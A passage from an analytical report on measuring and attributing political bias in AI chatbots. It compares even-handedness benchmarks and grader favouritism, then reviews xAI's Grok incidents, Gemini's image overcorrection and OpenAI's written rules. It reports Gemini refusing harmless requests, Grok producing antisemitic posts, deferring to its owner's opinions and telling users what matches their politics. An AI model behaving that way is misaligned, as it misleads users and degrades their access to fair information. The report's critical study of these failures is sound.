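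Anthropic also chose the set-up. It ran Claude with a system prompt that includes instructions to be even-handed, and Grok and Llama with their own system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It used the prompts that were publicly available and acknowledges that they can noticeably change the scores. Claude's prompt could therefore account for part of the five or six point gap between Claude and GPT-5, although Gemini came first without one.

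The third worry is that a grader may prefer writing that resembles its own. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs to test models trained on text from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. The paper warns that some of the improvement may only reflect the grader's preference for a related model's style.

People, rather than the company's model, can grade the answers, as in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall that Harrison described. A cheaper option is cross-grading, in which models from several companies grade the same answers.

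Cross-grading has found favouritism in some graders but not others. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade their own and each other's answers. Command-A, from the Canadian company Cohere, passed its own pairs of answers 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two graders did. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, the difference was within half a point. Claude was not among the graders, so these results can't rule out favouritism in Anthropic's test.

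*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on Claude. The researchers, led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote 50 pairs of political counterparts, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They told models to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each one is. Four models graded the answers, with one score for whether the rhetoric is alike on both sides and another for how helpful the answers are.

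GPT-5.5 ranked itself first of six commercial models on the average of the two scores, but the other three graders all ranked it fourth. DeepSeek also ranked itself first, but Gemini ranked DeepSeek first too. Claude ranked itself last. The model that Phan and colleagues trained won under all four graders, but the commercial models changed places, so their conclusion that the ranking holds whoever does the grading is correct only for their own model. The differences were often tiny. For example, 1.2 points separated the top four when GPT-5.5 was the grader.

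Cross-grading can identify a single grader whose scores differ from the others'. But if all the graders learned similar habits from similar text, they could agree with each other and still be wrong, and only a check by people of differing politics would reveal the error.

### Later results

Anthropic has kept using its test. Its *election safeguards update* gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 96%. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on tests made before release, compares that model only with other Claude models. It scored within about a point of two of them, and all three did better with extended thinking, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A small change to how the software handled unusual output formats also shifted the older models' scores slightly, so even one company's scores need to be compared with care when its testing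 software has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, still had a section on even-handedness.

The outside studies are more useful for comparing companies. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's prompt pairs on newer models, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Amayuelas and colleagues kept the grading method but wrote new prompts on 14 topics. They mostly tested smaller models and used Gemini 3 Flash as the grader.

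| Developer | Anthropic, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 | Amayuelas and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 99.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) | 89.9% (Grok 4 Fast) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 90% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 81.2% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) | 83.7% (GPT-5.4 mini) |
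| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 82% (V4 Pro) | not tested |

Google ranked first among these developers every time, under graders from three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places or tied. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% in Anthropic's results and 90% in the rerun. That five-point drop, for the same model on the same prompts, is larger than the gap between first and fourth place in Anthropic's original ranking.

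*Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tested ten models with a separate set of prompts and found more political bias in open-source models overall. The low scores for Llama and DeepSeek fit that finding. The institute considers true neutrality impossible and suggests that developers pick workable approximations.

High scores on Anthropic's test are also fairly easy to train for. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding helpful and balanced answers. Its even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98%, higher than that of any commercial model they tested. The training prompts differed from Anthropic's, so the model had not simply memorised the test. The result shows that training can make a model more even-handed, but the researchers, like the companies, were ranking their own model.

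### Why Grok gets such different labels

Grok scored 53% in the rerun, 43 points lower than in Anthropic's test. The newer version of Grok probably doesn't explain the drop, because Grok 4 averaged 50.5% and Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4% on Phan and colleagues' own test, which used the same graders and prompts for both. The change of grader can't explain much either, because Claude and Gemini lost only five or six points in the rerun. Anthropic had run Grok 4 with its system prompt and with thinking switched on, and either could have affected the score.

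Refusals account for only part of the drop. Grok 4.3 refused 10% of the time. If that means 10% of all answers, and every refusal affected only one side of a pair, refusals would make 20% of the pairs fail. But 47% of the pairs failed, so at least 27% must have failed because one side got a worse answer.

Tests also disagree about which side Grok takes. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the model-testing software company Promptfoo, gave Grok 4 and three competitors 2,500 political statements and required one sentence of clear agreement or disagreement with each. On a scale from 0 (far right) to 1 (far left), with 0.5 as the centre, Grok 4 averaged 0.655. The table compares this with other results for Grok.

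| Version | Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Anthropic | Write for each side in turn | 96% even-handed |
| Grok 4 | Promptfoo | Agree or disagree in one sentence | Left of centre |
| Grok 4.3 | Washington Post | Answer in up to 30 words | More left-only than right-only answers |
| Grok 4.3 | Phan and colleagues | Write for each side in turn | 53% even-handed |
| Grok 4.3 | Phan and colleagues | Choose between two policies | Right of centre |
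| Grok 4.7 | Convovo | Name a candidate, with web search | Republican in 92% of answers |

**What each test measures** explains much of the disagreement between rankings. The two results for Grok 4 are compatible, since a model can argue well for anyone who asks and still favour the left when it has to choose. But even two tests of political lean can give opposite results for the same version, as they did for Grok 4.3. In the policy test, each model repeatedly chose between pairs drawn from 136 US proposals, and the researchers placed its preferences on a scale with those of politicians. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, near Joe Biden at −9.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0. Grok scored +3.0, between Tulsi Gabbard at −1.0 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. These positions are rough because another language model simulated the politicians' preferences. Still, choosing between policies is a different task from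 composing an argument, and Grok's politics seem to depend on the task.

Grok's answers varied widely around their average, as they did in the Washington Post's test. Promptfoo rated 67.9% of them as strongly left or strongly right, and only 2.1% as centrist. The exact figures are uncertain, because the left, centre and right shares in Promptfoo's table add up to more than 100% for every model and the prompt forbade hedging. But if the pattern is right, reporters looking for either very conservative or very progressive answers from Grok would find many.

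Small changes in **wording** also affect the results. Phan and colleagues used five versions of each request. Grok 4.1 Fast's rhetoric was consistent across the two sides in 71% of cases when the prompt told it to argue a position, but in only 18% when the prompt said "Tell me how good" something is. Claude Opus 4.7's helpfulness was 90% with the first wording and 39% with the second. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave small open models from Google and Alibaba the Political Compass Test, using 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. All three factors shifted the results, as did letting a model write out its reasons before choosing. They also caution that a score near the centre may come from a model that answers at random.

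A **system prompt** can improve one measure of fairness while worsening another. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its app, the consistency of its rhetoric rose from 39.3% to 50.8%. Its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, because many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful, and the average barely changed. A company can therefore make its model look more balanced by making it more guarded. A test that reported only one of these scores would show either a clear improvement or a clear decline.

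Wang and colleagues found that adding the published prompt does not make an API test equivalent to an app test. The difference could be decisive for Grok, since its Republican picks in Convovo's test came from the API.

**Answer length** affects what a balanced answer looks like. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the Washington Post limited answers to 30 words of ninth-grade English, which almost no real user would request. This is a fair objection if the goal is to learn what users normally see, but it does less to explain the ranking, because every model had the same limit. The limit matters more when comparing that test with Anthropic's essays.

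**Web search** may have caused Grok's Republican picks, since Grok mostly declined to choose when Convovo turned search off. OpenAI left search out of its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. A model could therefore do well in OpenAI's test and still give slanted answers in the app when it searches the web.

**Model versions** from one company can differ more than models from different companies do. On Phan and colleagues' own test, GPT-5 averaged 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were 22 points apart, while the newest models from six companies were all within 9 points of each other. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67.5%, the best of any commercial model, but Grok 4.3 came last among the newest models. A headline about "Grok" or "ChatGPT" without a version number may be out of date within months.

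The choice of **grader** can shift every score. Grading the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini passed 85.9% and GPT-5.4 mini passed 97.2%. Amayuelas and colleagues examined 12 of the disputed pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. GPT-5.4 mini had passed pairs in which one answer listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one, or switched to a different question. A company scored by the lenient grader would look much fairer than a competitor scored by the strict one, even if their answers were equally balanced.

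The **choice of topics** has a similar effect. In the 11 models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested, even-handedness fell to between 60% and 75% on gender, immigration and climate change, but stayed above 82% on the other 11 topics. A test full of questions about schools and public transport would raise every model's score. Anthropic gives all its topics equal weight but concedes that an ideal test might weight them by their importance to the public. Test designers also have to decide what counts as a pair. Phan and colleagues match the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right activist Nick Fuentes, so a model that is harsher about Fuentes loses points whether or not the two deserve equal treatment.

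**Language** may matter more than the choice of company. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write for a position, against it and neutrally, and measured where the neutral text fell between the other two. The language of the prompt was associated with 62% of the systematic variation, and the model with only 12%. The same translated phrases were used for every model, so some of the language effect may come from the translations. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The rest was between individual prompts on the same topic in the same language, so any single answer is poor evidence of a model's politics.

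### What a fair comparison must hold constant or report

- The exact version of each model and the dates of the test.
- Whether the answers came from the API or the app, with the same choices about system prompts, thinking and web search for every developer. Where that is impossible, results with and without each feature.
- The full prompts, with several wordings of each, the languages used and any limit on length.
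- The list of topics and a separate score for each.
- Graders from at least two companies, a check by people from both political sides, and the scores each grader gave its own company's model.
- Refusals, helpfulness and which side got the better answer, alongside the overall score.
- How much the scores change when the test is repeated.
- Who designed, ran and paid for the test, and whether they have a model in the ranking.

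## How to tell whether a slant was put there on purpose: the case of Grok

A test can show that a model favours one side, but not that anyone intended it to. Intent is easiest to investigate in Grok's case because its owner complains in public about individual answers, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and the chatbot's worst failures happened on X, where anyone could take a screenshot. Five episodes between February and July 2025 led critics to accuse xAI of political manipulation. The company attributed four of them to an employee's mistake, an unauthorised edit, old code and a quirk of the model's reasoning. The fifth was an instruction that xAI itself published.

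### Evidence from weak to strong

Evidence of intent is strong if it would rarely appear at a company where nobody wanted a slant. A measured slant is therefore very weak evidence, because most leading models lean left on American political questions, and training text and reviewers' habits could produce that lean without anyone intending it. Grok itself gave left-leaning answers that annoyed its owner, Elon Musk. When the commentator Jordan Peterson complained about them, Musk replied that Grok had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral.

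A tester learns more by comparing a model's answers with and without its system prompt. If the slant differs, the instructions cause part of it, but whoever wrote them may not have been thinking about politics. An instruction to be brief may cause the model to leave out the second half of a balanced answer, and an instruction to stop hedging may turn a mild preference into a firm one.

If Grok's answers change just after its instructions do, the timing is a further clue to whether the slant is deliberate, because the change may follow a complaint from the owner. The timing may also be a coincidence, since developers often change the model, the search system and the prompt in the same week. Grok also reads new posts on X, so its answers can change when nobody has edited anything.

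An instruction with political content is much harder to explain as an accident, because somebody had to write it. But that person may have acted without approval, or may have wanted to make the model more neutral. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, reprints a Grok 4 system prompt that allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". This is deliberate tuning, but its stated aim is neutrality. Instructions that no outsider has read, such as those that Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) mentions in some of Convovo's requests to Grok, aren't evidence either way.

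The strongest evidence that a slant is deliberate is a statement by the company or its owner of what they intend. Such a statement isn't conclusive, because owners exaggerate, engineers don't always deliver what the owner promised, and "fixing bias" can mean moving a left-leaning model to the centre. It is most convincing when the company follows it with a matching instruction and the model's answers then move in the promised direction.

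A chatbot's statements about its own programming deserve almost no weight. A model has no reliable information about how its developers built it, and will generate a plausible account when asked. During the July episode, Grok posted that "Elon's recent tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters", according to a letter from members of Congress reported by News From The States. But SpaceDaily reports that when the news agency AFP asked Grok whether its programming told it to consult Musk's opinions, it answered no. Critics could cite the first statement and xAI the second.

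### Separating the instructions from the model

The basic comparison is a subtraction:

effect of the instructions = score with the system prompt − score of the same model without it

Suppose a model's net lean is 25 points to the left without a system prompt and 10 points to the left with one. The prompt's effect is 10 − 25 = −15, meaning it moved the model 15 points to the right, though the model still leans left. Someone who tested only the app would find a mildly left-leaning product and have no reason to look for an instruction that moved it to the right.

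Testers can do the same for a single line by deleting it and asking the questions again, a method called ablation. They need to ask each question many times because a chatbot's answers vary between runs. They must also keep the search settings the same, or the difference will include the effect of whatever the chatbot found.

Comparing a model's answers with and without its system prompt misses anything the developer does in training. If a company spent months rewarding conservative answers, the model would give them either way, and the measured effect of the prompt would be zero. To detect that, a tester has to ask successive versions of the model the same questions. Even a clear change between versions may be a side effect of training for something else.

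### The edits of February and May

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and found, in its displayed reasoning, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, blamed the instruction on an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to Fortune (2025). He said xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". The programmer and blogger Willison reproduces a later-deleted post in which Babuschkin added that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it.

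The instruction's wording leaves little doubt that its purpose was to protect two people from criticism. VentureBeat reports that users called it reputation management. xAI disputes only whose purpose it was, and its account is plausible, because a company that had planned the censorship would probably not have left the instruction where any user could read it.

The account fits later tests less well. In April, Grok still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed again. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. Live web sources might also explain the softer answers, since by April there were many articles online about the affair.

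On May 14 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about a baseball player's salary, a picture of a dog or the renaming of a streaming service. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a review of these episodes for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) notes that there is no evidence that the South African state has organised killings of white farmers. The reply about baseball described the claim as "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it, so in that reply, at least, Grok introduced the subject without endorsing the claim.

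xAI's explanation came late the next day. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and core values. Whoever made it had got round the code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI did not say who had made the change, and that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans.

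Most of this fits what outsiders saw. The replies started suddenly and stopped within hours, as one would expect from an edit to a prompt, and two computer scientists had already named the prompt as the likely cause. xAI also confirmed the most important fact, that somebody had written a political instruction. But it gave no evidence that the editor had acted alone, and it gave less detail than in February, when it said where the employee involved then used to work.

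The edit may have had an unintended effect. On May 15 Grok generated a statement that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives about South Africa had affected Grok's answers on other subjects. This is a guess based partly on Grok's own version of its prompt, which Platformer warns against trusting. If it is right, xAI had seen by mid-May that a political instruction on one topic could lead to much worse output on another.

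### The "politically incorrect" instruction

The July instruction followed a public dispute over Grok's answers. In June a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

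On July 4 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. A few days later its published prompt included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the May version had only warned against automatic deference to mainstream authorities and media, and that it is unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

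Users soon collected partisan answers from Grok. One user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, and Grok answered yes, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. It answered no when the same user asked about Republicans. The blogger thezvi quotes both replies in *No, Grok, No* and thinks they could be deliberate but could also come from Grok relying on whichever source it happened to find. Asking the same question about both parties is a good informal test of even-handedness, but this is only one pair of answers, and the people who share such exchanges select them for their shock value.

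### The posts of July 8

On July 8, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name mocked children who had died in floods in Texas. Grok replied that such surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it later called itself "MechaHitler". Other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies about real people. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time that day, according to *MechaHitler*, a documentary by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

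xAI apologised and gave a detailed explanation three days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, the company said, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had added a set of deprecated, meaning retired, instructions to what Grok read before answering. They stayed active for 16 hours. The fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in xAI's words as reported by NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

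Through ablations and other experiments, xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that together these instructions led Grok to put engagement above its core values, reinforce hate speech already in a thread and follow earlier posts when it should have refused. The company removed the code and rebuilt the system. Jewish Insider reports that xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in an August letter to members of Congress.

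The timing supports this account. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., within minutes of when text replies stopped. Polish users were already getting abusive answers on Tuesday morning, when it was still night in California, whereas 80,000 Hours describes the previous day's replies as neutral in tone. According to reports collected by thezvi, only the public bot went wrong, while the private Grok tab behaved normally, as one would expect if the fault lay in code that fed the bot. But the two may have been running different models, since 80,000 Hours sees decent evidence that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model behind the bot that weekend.

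The published prompts are weaker evidence than they should be. Willison first guessed that the "politically incorrect" line had caused the posts, but xAI blamed different lines, which had never appeared in its published prompts. The explanation may be innocent, since xAI might have retired those lines before it began publishing in May. Even then, outsiders have only the company's word for what the lines were and when they were in use. The mismatch also shows that a published prompt can differ from the one a product is running on.

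Partisan answers from before the update are a bigger problem for xAI. Besides the replies about Democrats and Republicans, thezvi quotes an exchange in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios and linked this to "subversive" themes in films. thezvi says these replies came before the Hitler posts. If they also came before 11 p.m. on July 7, the old code can't explain them, and the newly published instructions are a more likely cause.

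The claim that the fault was independent of the model is only partly convincing. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objects that a change to the system prompt can't push other models into Nazism. thezvi is confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had this effect, and thinks further training probably played a part. thezvi also quotes an observer who noticed that xAI had removed warnings about trusting X posts two days earlier. After the bot came back, Musk announced that xAI was giving up on trying to fix it through the system prompt, because several hours of work had failed to avoid both MechaHitler and a "woke" model. The old lines may well have triggered the posts, but the model seems to have been unusually easy to trigger. Running the same lines on several companies' models would show how much of the effect came from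 Grok itself.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That would explain its replies to users who baited it, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. PC Gamer reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression", an explanation that fits the company's account better.

Even if xAI's account is entirely correct, a bug explains only why the old instructions became active, not why someone at xAI had written them. According to 80,000 Hours, the instructions also described Grok as "maximally based", where "based" is slang for scornful of liberal opinion. The bug therefore reactivated an earlier attempt at political tuning.

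### Searching for Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out the next day, and users soon noticed that it looked up the views of its owner, Elon Musk. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before giving a one-word answer, "Israel". Gizmodo reports that it did not check Musk's opinion on less sensitive topics. When AFP asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok's answer included a warning that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision", but AFP found that most answers didn't mention Musk.

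Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) calls these searches "the real smoking gun". It relies on tests by Willison, but Willison (2025), in *Grok*, thinks there is "a good chance this behavior is unintended". He got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. He guesses that Grok, when asked for an opinion it did not have, reasoned that Musk's view was relevant because Musk owns xAI, the company that built it.

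Two small observations support Willison. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. In another user's test, it searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". If Grok were following an order to copy Musk, its behavior should not depend so heavily on the word "you". But the tests can't rule out that Grok learned to defer to its owner during training, because what it learned there would not appear in any prompt.

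On July 15 xAI gave the same explanation as Willison. It also said that Grok, asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. To stop the searches for Musk's views, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis" and not on opinions that Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had expressed. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how people view system prompts, xAI had added the same line to the prompt for the bot on X three days earlier, next to an instruction never to "parrot the crap from context". The fix suggests that the company did not want the searches, at least once they were public.

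### The New York Times replay

Because xAI had published several versions of the prompt, The New York Times could test the instructions separately from the model. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok, when asked with the May 16 prompt whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, replied that it couldn't say "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. Musk's complaint in June was about the same subject, although the two claims are not exact opposites, since one side can commit more attacks while the other kills more people.

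By July 11, Grok's answers had shifted right on more than half of the 41 questions (at least 21) and left on about a third (roughly 14). Under the newest prompt, which told it not to trust mainstream media blindly, Grok said there were only two genders. Three days earlier, it had said the number was potentially infinite. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes one exception to the conservative trend since May, immediately after the antisemitic posts. The Decoder says xAI had temporarily withdrawn the "politically incorrect" prompt at that point, so the exception fits the idea that the instructions were driving the trend.

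The Times sees Grok's shift to the left on a third of the questions as a sign that Musk's control has limits. But the new prompts may have made Grok blunter in general. A model that gave mildly liberal answers on abortion and mildly conservative ones on regulation would then move further left on abortion and further right on regulation. If so, part of the rightward movement also came from bluntness, and the instructions had a smaller partisan effect than the headline suggests.

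The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, though they were not necessarily centrist, since ChatGPT leans left in most tests. This comparison comes closest to the subtraction set out earlier, and it is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics. The Decoder concludes that the slant in the public version resulted from deliberate editorial choices. That conclusion depends on the wording of the prompts and on Musk's promises to change particular answers, because the replay alone can't establish intent.

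A replay through the API also leaves out much of the context the bot on X has. The bot reads the thread it is replying to, and xAI blamed this for Grok's July 8 posts. The prompt lines xAI blamed were also missing from its published prompts, so a replay of those prompts would not have included them.

Musk is most directly linked to Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok first named misinformation and disinformation, and Musk wrote that he would "fix that by morning". Afterwards it named low fertility rates, one of Musk's main concerns, according to WUSF (2025). A single answer can change by chance, but this change followed a public promise and matched Musk's own opinion.

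### Aim, accepted risk and negligence

The word "deliberate" can blur the differences between three charges. Someone aims at a slant if they make a change to move the model's answers towards one side. A company accepts a foreseeable risk if it wants something else, such as a less "woke" chatbot, and goes ahead despite recognising that hateful output may follow. It is negligent if it misses a danger that ordinary testing or supervision would have revealed.

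| Episode | Political aim | Risk or negligence |
|---|---|---|
| February instruction | Yes, by one employee according to xAI | Negligent review |
| May instruction | Yes, by someone xAI did not name | Negligent review again, three months later |
| "Politically incorrect" instruction | Yes, and the company published it | Accepted risk, at the latest when xAI restored it |
| Posts of July 8 | None shown | Negligence, and possibly accepted risk |
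| Searches for Musk's posts | Probably none | Weak testing before release |

The "politically incorrect" instruction has the strongest evidence of a deliberate slant, because Musk's complaints, xAI's own text and the replayed answers all agree. Musk would say that he was correcting a left-wing bias, and the instruction did ask for well-substantiated claims. Those points bear on whether the tuning was justified, but it was deliberate either way.

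xAI withdrew the instruction after July 8, and on July 15 it went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. If its engineers sincerely believed that only the old code was to blame, this was consistent. But by then the company had seen Grok praise Hitler under related wording, so it can't have been unaware of the risk.

Nobody has produced evidence that xAI wanted the posts of July 8. They came a day before the launch of Grok 4, and the company took the bot's text replies offline and apologised. The case for negligence is much stronger. In May xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring, yet the old instructions ran for 16 hours, and by its own account it noticed the problem only on the morning of July 8. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI said in its first statement that day that it had "taken action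 to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which implies there had been no effective filter before. 80,000 Hours blames the failure mainly on haste, and says that xAI released Grok 4 within about a week of finishing its training.

Proving that xAI knowingly accepted the risk would require knowing what its staff had seen in advance. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks which tests xAI runs before an update, whether any of them check for antisemitism, and whether it followed a different process on May 14. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that lawmakers called the company's lack of safeguards "reckless" and asked whether there had been warning signs. Jacky Rosen, a Democratic senator who led a bipartisan letter, later said that xAI "failed to answer any of our questions", according to Senator Rosen's office. Without those answers, negligence is a safer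 charge than knowingly accepting the risk. The same distinction applies to the abusive images that Grok made for users in 2026.

Critics also cite the pattern of episodes as evidence of intent. The February, May and July 8 episodes each have an innocent explanation, but in all three Grok's output favoured Musk or moved towards the far right. If such accidents were equally likely to go either way, all three would go that way one time in eight. That is weak evidence of a plan, and it is weaker still if the accidents had a common cause. When a company's staff keep rewriting prompts to make a chatbot less "woke", even honest mistakes will tend to push in one direction.

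### Grok in 2026

xAI's public collection of prompts was still online in 2026, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a software directory, shows. But in April Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Either he overlooked xAI's collection or he no longer counted it as a record of what Grok runs on. Since the lines that xAI blamed for July 8 were never in it, the second view would be understandable.

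The best evidence of a political change in Grok in 2026 comes from its answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The study tested Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each political identity. An AI grader scored every answer that took a position, from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

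Grok 3 agreed with both liberal and conservative users. On a scale where higher scores are more liberal, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, averaging 0.83 for those with strong views, but its answers to strong liberals fell to between 3.9 and 4.7. The overall averages, 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, hide this change because both versions often refused to take a position and refusals were counted as 5.

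Timoneda notes that the new pattern matches Musk's public opinions, but whether xAI intended it "is not observable from the outside". On the scale of evidence for intent, this case has a measured slant and a change between versions, but no instruction or statement to connect them. Training for some other purpose could have caused the pattern. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so no one can repeat the comparison with and without a system prompt.

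## Political choices made by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek

No other large developer has an owner who promises on social media to change individual answers, so the evidence about the other five comes from apologies, published rules and the behaviour of their models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each acknowledged adjusting how their products handle politics or identity, and each described the aim as some kind of fairness. DeepSeek must obey a Chinese law that limits what its products may say about the state. None of these choices explains why most leading models lean left on American issues, and much of that lean was probably unintended.

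### Google's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini a feature that created images of people. Users of X soon posted the results of asking it for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope or German soldiers in 1943. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, almost everyone in these images was Black, Asian or from another non-white group. Conservative commentators took the images as proof that Google was rewriting history to suit a "woke" agenda, and the company switched the feature off after three weeks.

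In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users are all over the world. The tuning was meant for requests such as football players or somebody walking a dog, but it "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google wanted and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said "this wasn't what we intended" and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group.

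Google's statement confirms half of the charge, that it chose to vary the people in its pictures by default. Whether that choice is fair is a political dispute. The false history looks like an accident, since it is hard to see what a company with a progressive agenda would gain from pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google was still careless, because a tester who typed "a medieval pope" would have found the fault quickly.

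Google did not explain in its apology how Gemini changed users' requests. The Australian Academy of the Humanities suspects "prompt transformation", which OpenAI had used earlier to fix the opposite problem. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", so the company had software add words such as "African" or "Asian" to what users typed. If Gemini worked the same way, a request for "a German soldier in 1943" could have reached the image model as "an Asian German soldier in 1943". The academy concedes that it doesn't know whether Google used this method. Brookings suggests that the overcorrection may have happened in training instead.

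Much less is known about Google's choices for text. In the Brookings quizzes, Gemini was the only chatbot that consistently refused to answer because, it said, an AI has no political beliefs. Such consistent refusals are unlikely to be a side effect of something else, so Google probably trained or instructed Gemini to withhold opinions. The wording and date of any such rule are unknown.

### The written rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

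OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI summarizes one of its principles, "Seek the truth together", as helping people make their own decisions and not steering them with an agenda. The list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that the rules have different ranks. "Assume an objective point of view" is a user-level rule, so a user can override it by asking for a one-sided essay. The ban on helping with targeted manipulation of political views is not a user-level rule.

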